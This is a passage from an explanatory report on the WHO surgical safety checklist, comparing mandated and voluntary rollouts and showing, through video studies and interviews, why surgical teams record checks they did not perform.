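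The sign-out results suggest that something like this happened. When teams completed only two of the three parts, they had nearly always skipped the sign-out, and complications were about four percentage points more common than when they completed all three. The sign-out can catch a missing sponge or help the recovery staff prepare, but it comes too late to correct a missed antibiotic, so a four-point benefit from this one conversation is hard to believe. Mayer and colleagues suspect that teams skip it because the anaesthetist needs to wake the patient and the nurses need to prepare for the next case. A difficult operation would add to those demands and also make complications more likely.

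The researchers estimated that complications would fall by 14% if every team completed all three parts. They call this figure crude and expect the checklist's true contribution to be smaller. They had no data from before England's mandate, so they couldn't determine whether it reduced complications.

### Scotland

Scotland also made the checklist compulsory, but as part of the Scottish Patient Safety Programme, a large government initiative that began in 2008. The programme asked nurses or doctors at each hospital to lead the work of introducing the checklist. It offered training, allowed local changes to the list and held national meetings twice a year where hospitals could exchange ideas. Staff also recorded how often each operating theatre used the checklist, and charts in the theatre suites showed the results so that everyone could see differences between theatres.

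Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, examined 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation between 2000 and 2014. They used an interrupted time series, which compares results after a change with the trend before it. The in-hospital death rate barely changed until 2007. It then fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2010, while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and by about 0.02 points a year afterwards.

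By 2014 the death rate was 0.46%. It would have been about 0.72% if the earlier trend had continued, so the researchers estimate a relative reduction of 36.6% (95% interval 17.9% to 55.2%). In the *BMJ* debate, Haynes and Gawande put the reduction at 39%, which matches the fall from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014 without adjusting for the earlier trend. In 2014, Global News reported a 23% fall over six years, which it linked to a set of measures that included the checklist.

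A sudden fall after a long flat trend is better evidence than a comparison of two short periods. Ramsay and colleagues also found no similar improvement among 5.8 million admissions without an operation. If Scottish hospitals had become better at looking after sick people in general, or had begun sending dying patients home earlier, deaths should have fallen in this group too.

The comparison is less useful for separating the checklist's effect from that of other changes in surgery. A shift towards less invasive techniques, for example, would lower deaths among surgical patients but not among the others. The surgical part of the programme also aimed to prevent infections and blood clots. The researchers say the checklist was the only one of the programme's ten main measures that specifically targeted surgical patients in this period, but they accept that they can't prove it caused the fall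 in deaths. They had no measure of how well teams used it, and no hospital-level data to show whether deaths fell first where staff adopted it first.

### South Carolina

In South Carolina, the state hospital association and Harvard researchers invited every hospital to join a voluntary programme with twelve steps, as Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* describes. Participants received coaching, team training and support from other hospitals. The fourteen hospitals that completed the programme together performed about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, according to Becker's ASC's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths*.

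The evaluation, *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), compared deaths within 30 days at these hospitals and at the rest. Mathias (2017) gives the figures:

| | 2010 | 2013 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hospitals that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% | 16% fall |
| 44 other hospitals | 3.50% | 3.71% | 6% rise |

The headline figure of 22% lower mortality compares hospitals that finished the program with those that didn't. Deaths fell by 16% in the hospitals that finished, and the rest of the difference comes from a rise in deaths at the others. The 22% figure is too high if that rise had causes specific to those hospitals, rather than showing what would have happened everywhere without the program.

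Across the state, the two changes nearly cancel out. Weighting the groups by their share of surgery gives a death rate of about 3.45% in 2010 and 3.36% in 2013. This fits the view Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick gave in the *BMJ* debate that the programme had no overall effect on deaths in South Carolina.

Critics argue that the 22% figure suffers from the same selection bias as Utrecht's completed checklists, this time among hospitals. A hospital that finishes a demanding twelve-step programme probably has stable management, interested surgeons and staff with time to spare, so it might have improved anyway. The two groups of hospitals started with similar death rates, but this doesn't show that their rates would have stayed similar without the programme.

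Haynes and Gawande "do not disagree" that such studies may simply identify teams with the capacity to improve, but reply that even motivated teams need a tool. They add that staff at the participating hospitals reported better communication and coordination, and that deaths fell most where teamwork improved most. This could mean that the checklist helped people work together, or that good managers improved both teamwork and patient care at the same time.

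A programme that works only in hospitals willing to complete it could still save many lives. But we can't predict from the 22% reduction what would happen if a government required the other 44 hospitals to go through the same twelve steps.

### What the rollouts say about mandates

If compulsion itself made checklists useless, Scotland should have seen little improvement, yet it had the largest fall in deaths. The amount of help that hospitals received matches the results better:

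| | Compulsory? | Help for hospitals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Yes, with public reporting | No required team training, but most hospitals ran some programme | No significant change in deaths or complications |
| England | Yes, within 12 months | Little, according to Haynes and Gawande | No before-and-after comparison |
| Scotland | Yes, within a national programme | Local leaders, training, data for each theatre | Deaths 36.6% below the earlier trend |
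| South Carolina | No | Coaching, team training, support from other hospitals | 22% lower mortality in hospitals that finished, no overall effect in the state |

Some Ontario hospitals started using the checklist in 2008, before the province required it, presumably out of enthusiasm. Urbach and colleagues found no sign that early adopters gained more than late ones. The comparison is rough, however, because their early group included every hospital that started before April 2010, and some of those were already responding to the September 2009 mandate.

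Good support doesn't guarantee a good result either. The review by de Jager and colleagues includes a US programme with team training, monitoring and coaching, in which the death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%. The study had fewer than 7,000 patients, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, it is a reminder that people tend to hear about the successful programmes.

The contrast between Ontario and Scotland may also be partly due to how long the researchers tracked deaths. Ontario's death rate fell about as fast as Scotland's did during its rollout. It dropped by 0.06 percentage points between two three-month windows whose midpoints were nine months apart, and at Scotland's pace it would have dropped by about 0.05 points in that time. But Scotland's decline continued for years, and the researchers could show that it broke with a flat trend. Ontario's small drop could be the start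 of a similar decline, the tail of an older one, or chance, and two three-month windows are too little data to tell which.

None of these studies compared compulsory and voluntary use with the same amount of support, so none can isolate the effect of a mandate. Ontario's government got nearly every hospital to report almost perfect compliance, but deaths did not fall by anywhere near as much as in the pilot. Scotland shows that a legal or administrative requirement can coexist with a large improvement, at least when hospitals also get leaders, training and regular data.

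Leape thought a mandate had come too early, because regulation works best once a practice of proven value is already the norm. Leape preferred to pay for groups of hospitals to learn together, and suggested that a state might need to spend $10 million to introduce this one practice properly. The model was a Michigan project that sharply reduced infections from intravenous lines in intensive care. Before a hospital could join, its chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and teams trained and prepared for five months before they began.

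A rapid mandate like England's also makes its effect harder to measure, because when every hospital has to adopt a practice at the same time, researchers can't compare hospitals that have it with hospitals that don't. A government could avoid this by phasing in the requirement in random order, as the Norwegian researchers did with their five surgical specialties. Every hospital would still get the checklist, and the government would find out whether the mandate had saved lives.

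## What the record says and what the team did

Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures came from the surgical teams themselves. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in the province. They found that teams went through the list inconsistently and that staff often recorded it as complete when it was not. Interviews can't measure the size of the problem. That requires comparing the record of an operation with what the team did during it, which one group in Denmark and another in Belgium have done using video. In both places, staff had recorded about twice as many items as the researchers saw the team complete.

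### How ticks become a compliance rate

In the Copenhagen gynaecology department that Møller and colleagues studied, only the operating-room nurses can tick the 28 items, and the electronic record does not show when each check took place or who took part. The entries would look the same whether a nurse ticked each box as the team spoke or ticked them all an hour later. Before the video study, the department relied on these ticks to know how its teams used the checklist.

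Ministries and the public usually see only a percentage, and its size depends on what someone decided to count. The Copenhagen videos could support three very different figures:

- 100%, for operations in which the team held a time-out.
- 47%, for items that someone spoke about at the right stage.
- 0%, for operations in which the team covered every item, since no team covered more than 72% of them.

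The third method gives long lists low scores even when teams complete most items. A team that completed each of 28 items 95% of the time, with lapses at random, would complete the whole list in 24% of operations (0.95²⁸). Brown, Bermingham and colleagues report in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* that observers at their Australian hospital found compliance of 3.5%. Depending on the scoring rule, a figure like that can mean that teams ignored the checklist or that nearly all of them missed an item or two.

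### The Copenhagen recordings

One operating room in the department has an OR Black Box, a system that records video, sound, the patient's vital signs and data from the surgical equipment. It recorded 47 consecutive operations between August and October 2021. The researchers excluded two, one because the sound failed and one because the patient withdrew consent. All but one of the remaining 45 were planned. Two or three researchers scored most of the videos together, and one of them scored the last ten alone.

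Nurses had recorded 89% of the items as done, but teams spoke only 47% of them aloud at the right stage. These averages appear to give each of the three pauses equal weight, and the video figure leaves out nine sign-outs that never happened. If we instead count every item in every operation, nurses ticked 1,086 of 1,260 and teams spoke 541, almost exactly half as many. The gap varied greatly from item to item:

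| Item | Ticked in the record | Spoken at the right stage |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (sign-in) | 87% | 100% |
| Mark on the surgical site | 64% | 0% |
| Whether the patient needs an antibiotic | 69% | 11% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Working pulse oximeter | 80% | 2% |
| Patient's identity (time-out) | 100% | 100% |
| Introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Surgeon's expected critical events | 91% | 69% |
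| Anaesthetist's expected critical events | 89% | 22% |
| Sponge, needle and instrument count* | 100% | 42% |
| Name of the procedure performed* | 100% | 94% |

*Share of operations with a sign-out: 42 according to the record, 36 on video.

Teams always confirmed who the patient was, but they rarely introduced themselves or discussed bleeding. WHO had said that nobody should remove the communication items from the checklist. In this operating room the items were still on the list, but teams had almost stopped doing some of them.

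The nurses underreported some checks as well as overreporting others. They ticked the patient's identity at sign-in in only 39 operations, although someone had confirmed it aloud in all 45. In 31 operations they ticked nearly the whole sign-in, including the risk of heavy blood loss every time, even though teams mentioned that risk in only two of the 45 operations. In the other 14 they left most of the anaesthetic items blank. The most likely explanation is that some nurses ticked the sign-in as a block while others left the anaesthetist's items alone. If so, the record reflects the habits of whoever was at the computer more than what the team discussed.

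The median time-out lasted 0.7 minutes (42 seconds), and the shortest about 12 seconds. WHO wants each pause to take no more than a minute, so a short one isn't a fault in itself. But covering all eight items in 42 seconds would leave about five seconds for each, and teams covered fewer than four on average.

On average, 76% of the people present were paying attention. The share fell from 86% at the sign-in to 77% at the time-out and 66% at the sign-out. The sign-in figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted people only when someone confirmed the patient's identity, and people came and went during the rest of the sign-in. Gynaecologists took part in the sign-in in only two operations. When new staff joined partway through an operation, nobody repeated any of the checks.

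### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

Møller and colleagues counted an unspoken item as not done, even when they could see that someone had done it. Staff had checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthesia machine, for example, but almost never confirmed this aloud. Timing also affected the scores. Staff counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the final closure of the wound, so fewer than half the counts earned credit. The patient's position scored zero because anyone who mentioned it did so before anaesthesia rather than at the time-out. Staff also performed some sign-in items before the patient entered the room.

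In a rough recount, crediting every operation with both equipment checks and the count raises the observed share of items from 43% to 52%. Crediting the patient's position in every operation too, which is generous, raises it to 56%. The recorded share is 86% by the same method, so these four items account for between a fifth and a third of the gap.

The rule also suits some items better than others. An anaesthetist who tests an oximeter silently is not box-ticking, because the oximeter works whether or not anyone announces it. But if a surgeon expects heavy bleeding and doesn't say so, the nurse who may have to fetch blood won't know about it. An early sponge count is an intermediate case, because the surgeon could still leave a sponge behind after it.

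The cameras may have made the teams more careful, since everyone had consented in writing to being recorded. But the system had been in use for nearly a year, and staff had probably grown used to it. Any remaining effect would most likely make the observed figures better than those in ordinary practice.

### The company behind the recorder

The surgeon Teodor Grantcharov, who co-wrote the study, has a commercial interest in the recorder. He founded Surgical Safety Technologies, which sells the Black Box, and holds several patents, according to Stanford Medicine. Axios' *Surgical Safety Technologies raises $15M Series A* (2023) reported that the company had its technology in 24 hospitals when it raised $15 million from investors. It now trades as Aimbient, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Teodor Grantcharov, M.D., Ph.D., FACS, FRCS*. The researchers scored the videos at the company's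 premises in Toronto, and the company features the results on its website.

A company that sells recorders gains when hospitals learn that their paperwork is unreliable, so choices that widen the gap, such as the strict scoring rule, deserve scrutiny. But most of the gap remains under a more lenient count, and Grantcharov was not one of the three people who scored the videos. Observers who never used the company's recorders have also found large gaps between records and practice.

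### The Belgian recordings

*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) covers 212 procedures at one Belgian centre between May 2021 and December 2022, studied with the same recording system. These were endovascular procedures, in which surgeons treat blood vessels from the inside, performed in an operating room with built-in imaging equipment. The researchers looked only at the time-out.

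Staff recorded an average of 95.5% of the items as done, but the researchers observed only 46.8%. The median number of items completed was 15 in the record and seven on video. The patient's name was one of the few items on which the record and the video agreed. In about one procedure in eight, the team never started the time-out.

For the time-out alone, the Copenhagen figures are 95% recorded and 47% observed, almost the same as in Belgium. The close match is partly luck, because the two hospitals used different lists for different kinds of surgery. But it makes a gap peculiar to one Danish department unlikely.

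In a study of Belgian surgeons, those with more experience were less likely to start the time-out or to complete it thoroughly. This matters beyond their own operations because surgeons influence how seriously everyone else takes the checklist, as Turley and Brindle argue in their commentary on the study.

The Belgian researchers compared a paper list used in 70 procedures with an electronic one used in 142. They found no significant difference in communication, attitude or engagement. Turley and Brindle find this encouraging, because they had worried that a screen would make people talk to each other less. It is only partly reassuring, because teams completed fewer items with the electronic list.

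### What observers found before video

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter, Hawkins and colleagues, 2012) reports the same problem at a children's hospital. Staff had documented the pre-incision checks in 100% of operations, yet teams had either skipped most of the items or not performed them as designed. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (Pickering and colleagues, 2013) covers 294 operations that researchers watched at five hospitals in Britain. Administrative audits put checklist use at 95%, but teams communicated all the information in only 55% of cases. Møller and colleagues cite an audio-recording audit by Salgado, Barber and Danic (2019) as further evidence of a gap between reported and actual use.

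A visible observer may change what a team does, so Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, trained operating-room staff to observe their colleagues without telling the team. They collected 854 observations at ten hospitals. Before the incision, teams confirmed the patient and procedure at least 95% of the time, but they introduced themselves in only 30% of cases and discussed expected blood loss in 19%. As in Copenhagen, teams confirmed basic facts more often than they had the conversations on the checklist. Biffl and colleagues point out that introductions may be unnecessary when people work together every day, and that their observers may not have noted when this was the case.

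At five English hospitals, trained assessors watched 565 time-outs and 309 sign-outs, and team members failed to pause or focus in more than 70% of cases. In Copenhagen, 77% of people paid attention during the time-out. These results are compatible because the English figure is a share of cases and the Danish one is a share of people. If six people each pay attention 77% of the time, independently of one another, all six do so in 0.77⁶, or 21%, of time-outs, and at least one is distracted in the other 79%.

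Some hospitals do much better. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* describes one with high compliance. Most time-outs there took less than a minute, and observers saw at least one distracted person in only 10.2% of them. Teams stopped ten time-outs because of a safety concern, so the pause gave people a chance to raise a problem before the incision.

Recording lets researchers study far more operations than observers could attend. *Remote assessment of real-world surgical safety checklist performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2023) analysed 7,243 operations at seven North American centres that used the Black Box. Teams held a time-out in 98.4% of them but a debriefing at the end in only 62.3%.

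### Rating how well a team runs the checklist

Counting spoken items misses much of what makes a pause useful. One person can read out the entire list while everyone else prepares equipment. To capture this, the Belgian researchers used CheckPOINT, a form on which an observer gives the team four scores from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive):

- Adherence to the items on the checklist.
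- Effectiveness of the team's communication.
- Attitude towards the checklist.
- Engagement of the people in the room.

CheckPOINT grew out of an earlier scale, WHOBARS. Devcich, Weller and colleagues (2016) developed WHOBARS because the checklist depends on constructive engagement from the whole team (*A behaviourally anchored rating scale for evaluating the use of the WHO*). A behaviourally anchored scale describes the behaviour that deserves each score, so observers don't have to decide for themselves what "good" means. CheckPOINT keeps the earlier scale's focus on communication and teamwork and adds a score for adherence.

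In an invented example, a nurse reads every item clearly while the surgeon adjusts a lamp and the anaesthetist looks at a phone. An observer might score this team 7 for adherence and 2 for engagement. Another team that skips two items but stops work, faces each other and discusses a worrying scan would score higher for engagement than for adherence. A compliance audit would rank the first team higher. The Belgian teams scored significantly lower on engagement than on the other three measures.

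The form requires little training, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Is Your Surgical Safety Checklist Working?* (2024). Turley and Brindle report that the Belgian raters agreed well with each other but only moderately with their own earlier scores. Turley helped develop CheckPOINT, and the Belgian researchers were the first outside the original group to use it. Agreement between raters also doesn't establish that a team scoring 6 catches more errors than a team scoring 3.

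### What the gap could mean for errors

A simple calculation shows why a manager should care whether the true figure is 95% or 47%. Suppose 1,000 operations contain 20 latent errors, meaning mistakes that have already happened but have not yet hurt anyone. Each concerns something on the checklist, and speaking the relevant item aloud reveals the error 80% of the time. The expected number of errors caught is

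errors present × share of items spoken × chance that speaking reveals the error.

At the recorded completion rate of 95%, the check would catch 20 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 15 errors. At the observed rate of 47%, it would catch 20 × 0.47 × 0.80, or between 7 and 8. A manager who trusts the record would expect about five errors to be missed, when the real number is 12 or 13.

This assumes that teams skip items equally often whether or not there is an error, which may not be true. Teams in Utrecht seem to have skipped the checklist most often when patients were in danger, and hurried operations may also contain more errors. If teams said only 30% of the relevant items aloud in the operations with errors, they would catch about five errors. But people may speak up more when something looks wrong. If teams said 70% of the relevant items aloud, they would catch about 11.

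The number of errors caught also depends on the kind of error. If all 20 errors were mistaken identities, a team that behaved like those in Copenhagen would say the item aloud every time and catch 16. If all 20 were missing marks on the skin, the team would never say the item aloud and would catch none with the checklist, although a surgeon might still notice before cutting.

### What the recordings leave open about patients

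Neither the Danish nor the Belgian researchers measured whether better use of the checklist led to fewer deaths or complications. Møller and colleagues reported that eight of the 45 patients returned to hospital within 30 days. Teams had covered 43% of the sign-in items and 45% of the time-out items for these eight, close to the averages for all patients, but eight patients are far too few to reveal a link. The researchers also didn't check whether patients received antibiotics in the many operations where nobody mentioned them.

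In *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes*, Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues did use Black Box recordings to look for such a link. According to Møller and colleagues, they found that patients did better when teams executed the checklist well. Grantcharov is also an author of the Al Abbas study. Video is a far better measure of what teams do than ticks are, but it can't remove the problem seen in Utrecht, where teams may have found it easier to complete the list for patients who were already likely to do well.

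The recordings also don't show why Ontario's results were so much weaker than those of the early studies. The interviews with Ontario staff support Leape's suspicion that the reported rate was too high. But the Norwegian trial also relied on nurses' own reports, so its teams may have skipped many items too. We could blame Ontario's result on box-ticking only if we knew that its teams used the checklist less well than the teams in the early studies.

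## Why people tick without checking

People can support a checklist and still not use it properly. In *Surgical checklists*, O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013) surveyed 107 theatre staff at an Irish hospital. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses each most often agreed strongly that the checklist should be mandatory, and most often disagreed strongly that everyone stops and listens while the team runs it. Only 43% of staff replied, and supporters may have been more likely to do so, but dislike of the checklist does not fully explain its poor use.

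*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) provides the closest look at the other reasons. Observers spent 112 hours at two British hospitals and one in a low-income African country, and interviewed 39 staff. At the African hospital, nurses always ticked the boxes for team introductions and surgical site marking, although no team ever made introductions and the hospital had no markers. One nurse had ticked that a specimen was correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient. Evidence like this can show how a cause works, but not how much of the gap between records and practice that cause explains.

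### Checks that almost never find anything

Suppose a checklist item catches an error once in every 500 uses. A nurse who runs the checklist 200 times a year would see a catch about every two and a half years, and roughly one nurse in seven would see none in five years. A hospital that performs 20,000 operations a year would have 40 catches, but few of its staff would see more than one. A nurse who stops looking will also find no errors, which seems to confirm that the check is unnecessary.

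*CORESS Feedback* (Corbett, 2025), a collection of confidential reports from surgeons, includes a case that NHS England first published in 2014. A patient's heart stopped four days after a valve replacement, and the resuscitation trolley had no leads for the pacemaker or the defibrillator. Staff checked the trolley every morning, and that day they had ticked the leads as present. They later said the checklist was long and complex, and that the checks seemed unnecessary because usually nothing was wrong.

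Paterson, McKie and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers and facilitators associated with the implementation of surgical safety checklists*, reviewed 34 interview and observation studies. One person quoted in the review worried that if the answer is "no" or "not applicable" in 999 of 1,000 cases, the team will miss the one "yes". At all three hospitals that Aveling and colleagues visited, some staff believed that the errors the checklist covers could never happen there. Yet one of the British hospitals had already had an operation on the wrong site, and surgeons at Mbile had performed major operations on the wrong patients.

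Psychologists have studied a related problem in the laboratory, where people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues found the effect again in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). It may be even stronger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), players of a search game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An error that turns up once in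 500 checks, or 0.2% of the time, is almost as rare as the items players usually missed.

Searchers can miss a target because they can't tell it apart from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity mainly affects how much evidence people demand. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was not significantly smaller among professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners than among novices, so expertise doesn't seem to protect against it.

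*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from real work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in a test session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The test session differed from normal work in setting as well as in the share of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

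The laboratory results may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which rarely happens at work. Small studies tended to report the biggest effects. The cause is also in dispute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues repeatedly asked 60 people whether they had been thinking about the task. Most of the extra misses seemed to come from mind wandering, although the researchers think rarity probably has some direct effect too.

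Searching an image also differs from running a checklist because participants in these experiments had to look at every image before answering, whereas a nurse can tick a box without looking at anything. The experiments therefore help explain why someone who looks might miss an unmarked site or an empty hook on a trolley, but they are less useful for explaining why people stop looking.

### When the record becomes the goal

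In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because regulators, courts and the public expect them, whether or not the procedures help. Following the procedures closely can get in the way of the work, so organisations separate the two, which sociologists call decoupling. The procedure satisfies outsiders while staff carry on much as before. Decoupling lasts because managers trust that staff follow the procedure and seldom inspect what they do.

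If this applies to checklists, hospitals should keep records of them but rarely examine how teams use them. Palm and Braut (2024), in *Obstacles to using the safe surgery checklist*, found this when they interviewed 14 doctors and nurses at two Norwegian university hospitals. Staff were supposed to record the checklist in the patient's file, but some were unsure where to enter it, and nobody monitored its use or used the data to improve it. Mbile had adopted the checklist as official policy through an international partnership, but nobody monitored its use there either. A simpler explanation for both cases is that observing teams is expensive, and a hospital may lack the staff to do it even if its managers sincerely want the checklist to work.

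Individuals can also start to treat the record as the goal. At the two British hospitals, internal audits recorded checklist use above 90%, and staff who refused to take part could face disciplinary action. But the audits generally did not show how teams ran the checklist. In every operation the observers saw, staff used the checklist and filled in the form, but people often kept preparing equipment during the time-out, and teams often left the sign-in until the patient was unconscious and could not confirm anything.

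Even so, the British teams used the checklist better than the team at Mbile. They made the checks aloud in front of everyone present, whereas a nurse at Mbile usually filled in the form alone. This suggests that audits and sanctions can produce more than paperwork, although the British hospitals also had more equipment and an extra year of practice. Observers had a narrower effect at Mbile. During their two-week visit, staff went from using the checklist in a few operations to using it in all of them, but they filled in the forms no more completely than before.

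The false ticks at Mbile are harder to explain, because a nurse there said nothing happened to people who left the form blank. Aveling and colleagues think fear played a part. Staff regarded decisions about promotion and dismissal as unfair and did not trust the courts to protect them. A junior nurse in that position could see an honest blank on the form as evidence against them if a patient died.

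### Items that repeat other checks or do not fit the case

Duplication was the most common complaint about the checklist itself in the studies that Paterson and colleagues reviewed. British theatres had counted their instruments long before WHO included the count in its checklist. The Irish hospital's own form called for three checks of the patient's identity and six signatures before an operation. Someone who knows that two colleagues have already checked the name has less reason to look at the wristband. But when O'Connor and colleagues invited comments, two people complained of too much repetition and three wanted more, such as another check after the team had positioned the patient. Staff may resent a repeated question less if something could have changed since they last answered it.

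Other items don't suit the operation. One interviewee in the review said that staff always ask about antibiotics, although their team never uses them. An eye surgery department dealt with this by shortening its list. Norwegian staff complained instead that a yes or no was not enough. They wanted to record a drug's dose and the time they gave it, and those details would also be harder to fill in without checking.

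Staff at Mbile could not carry out some of the checks. The hospital had no markers and too few pulse oximeters for the number of operations, and doctors disagreed about when to give antibiotics because they had so few types to choose from. Nurses often ticked these boxes anyway. More training would not have helped, because the nurses generally knew what the items meant. With an honest record, managers would at least have known what to buy.

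### Asking a surgeon to stop

The coordinator who can hold up an operation is often a nurse, and the most senior surgeon in the room may be the one not listening. Paterson and colleagues concluded that uninterested surgeons were the most important barrier. A theatre practitioner at one of the British hospitals remembered two occasions when a surgeon refused to take part and walked away.

*Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* (Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 theatre nurses, all of whom described rank as a major obstacle. One junior nurse kept quiet when a surgeon ignored a colleague who was trying to run the list, because speaking up would look like correcting a superior. Another said they sometimes ticked the boxes quickly because the surgeon was impatient. For a nurse in that position, ticking the boxes is easier than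 confronting the surgeon or leaving the form blank and perhaps having to explain it.

Rank was an even bigger problem at Mbile, where the surgeons were all men and the only doctors in the room, while the nurses were often younger women. In Norway, younger nurses found it hard to ask experienced doctors to introduce themselves, and some people felt insulted that a colleague did not know who they were.

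Much of this evidence comes from nurses, who may notice the problem more because they have to run the checklist. In the Irish survey, nurses rated the barriers to using it as more serious than surgeons or anaesthetists did. This may also be because surgeons underestimate an obstacle they create. The Tunisian nurses said that when a senior surgeon openly supported the checklist, everyone joined in and the nurses felt able to lead it.

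### Too little time and too few people in the room

The Tunisian researchers also searched 760 patient files for a checklist. They found one for 48% of planned operations but only 10% of emergencies, and for 47% of daytime operations but 9% of those at night. Many night operations are probably emergencies, so the two differences may largely overlap. One nurse said that in an emergency the team thinks only about saving the patient and usually forgets the list. At Mbile, where shifts could last 36 hours, staff tended to abandon the checklist under pressure.

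Staff are also short of time at some points in ordinary operations, and even a short pause requires everyone to be present and free at once. On the Tunisian forms, staff had left 23% of the sign-out items blank, compared with 8% at the time-out and 5% at the sign-in. The nurses blamed competing tasks at the end of an operation, as Mayer and colleagues had in England. At one British hospital, an anaesthetist remembered the sign-out only after the surgeon had left. Irish anaesthetists complained that colleagues often ran the checklist while the anaesthetist was busy with the patient's airway.

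Running a checklist at the wrong moment can make it useless. Corbett describes a four-year-old girl who needed surgery for a hernia at her navel. To calm her, the trainee surgeon drew the site mark as a smiley face, but placed it too high on her abdomen. The team could accurately have ticked that the site was marked, but nobody inspected the mark when she arrived, and the time-out took place before the trainee had scrubbed in. The trainee then cut at the mark, and the consultant noticed the mistake on entering the room.

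### What a mandate adds

Low yield, rank and lack of time weaken checklists that nobody requires. The Tunisian nurses said that their hospital's policy did not include the checklist and that nobody monitored its use. A research team supported its introduction for 15 months with training and posters. In the best month, 24 of the 40 sampled files (60%) contained a checklist. The average was 42.5% over the 15 months and 29.4% over the four months after the support ended. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, although Aouicha and colleagues caution that the end of the support may not have caused it. These figures count forms in files, so the share of teams that made the checks could be lower.

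Without a mandate, people who don't want to use a checklist can skip it. A mandate gives them a reason to fill in the form anyway, especially if managers count forms. It can also add to duplication and time pressure.

A case in Corbett's collection shows how these pressures can combine. A surgeon who had expected to spend the day in clinic arrived late and learned that she would be operating. A new team briefing delayed the start further because nobody was used to it. The hospital had introduced it the week before, after an inspection by England's health care regulator. Someone had filled in the checklist in advance to "save time", recording that the site was marked when it was not. The surgeon removed the wrong patch of skin. Three days later the patient noticed that the patch she should have removed was still there, and it turned out to be cancer.

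But a mandate can make rank less of an obstacle. A practitioner at one of the British hospitals said their professional registration obliged them to follow the protocol, so they had to make even a reluctant surgeon stop. Senior colleagues there were ready to step in if a surgeon gave a nurse trouble. Almost half of the Tunisian nurses wanted the checklist in the hospital's rules for similar reasons. A rule gives a nurse more than their own opinion to cite, but it will not help much if managers side with the surgeon.

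### When skipping an item makes sense

Experts may have good reasons to leave something out. An anaesthetist at one of the British hospitals pointed out that teams do most of what is on the checklist most of the time without it. Another refused to give his name to colleagues he already knew and called the exercise ridiculous. An anaesthetist at Mbile made the strongest case, arguing that many patients would die if staff refused to operate without a pulse oximeter, because the hospital so often had none available. For those patients, following the checklist strictly could be more dangerous than ignoring it. Evans and colleagues argue more generally that it is usually sensible to doubt that something very rare has happened, although they think this habit may be harmful in medical screening.

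However, the rarity of errors alone is a poor reason to skip a check. If an item takes five seconds and catches one error in 500 uses, each catch takes about 42 minutes of the team's time. That is worthwhile if it stops a surgeon from removing the wrong kidney, but not if it only saves someone from fetching a spare clamp. Few people see enough catches to estimate from experience how often they happen. The person who decides to skip an item may also not be the one who suffers for it. The Norwegian staff who found introductions unnecessary were often experienced doctors, but skipping introductions sometimes left other people frustrated and unsure of themselves.

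Researchers could tell a sensible shortcut from neglect by checking whether the underlying work still gets done when a team skips the list. In the Norwegian trial, patients were less likely to receive antibiotics before the incision when staff used no part of the checklist. This looks more like neglect, although some of these patients may not have needed antibiotics.

Researchers could also look at when experts skip items. Good judgement should lead them to skip items when the risk is low and keep them when it is high. Teams in Tunisia and Utrecht seem to have done the opposite, skipping the list most often in emergencies or when patients were in danger. But a minute's delay may also do more harm in an emergency, so skipping the list could still have been good judgement. To settle this, researchers would need to know whether teams that abandoned the full list still discussed the most urgent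 items, such as blood loss. The finding that experienced Belgian surgeons were less thorough about the time-out fits either view.

A more direct test would plant errors, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and compare how many the experts catch with and without the items they consider unnecessary. The record is also a clue, because a surgeon with a good reason to leave out an item can write that the team omitted it, and a colleague can then question the decision. A false tick hides the decision from everyone, including the people who could change the list.

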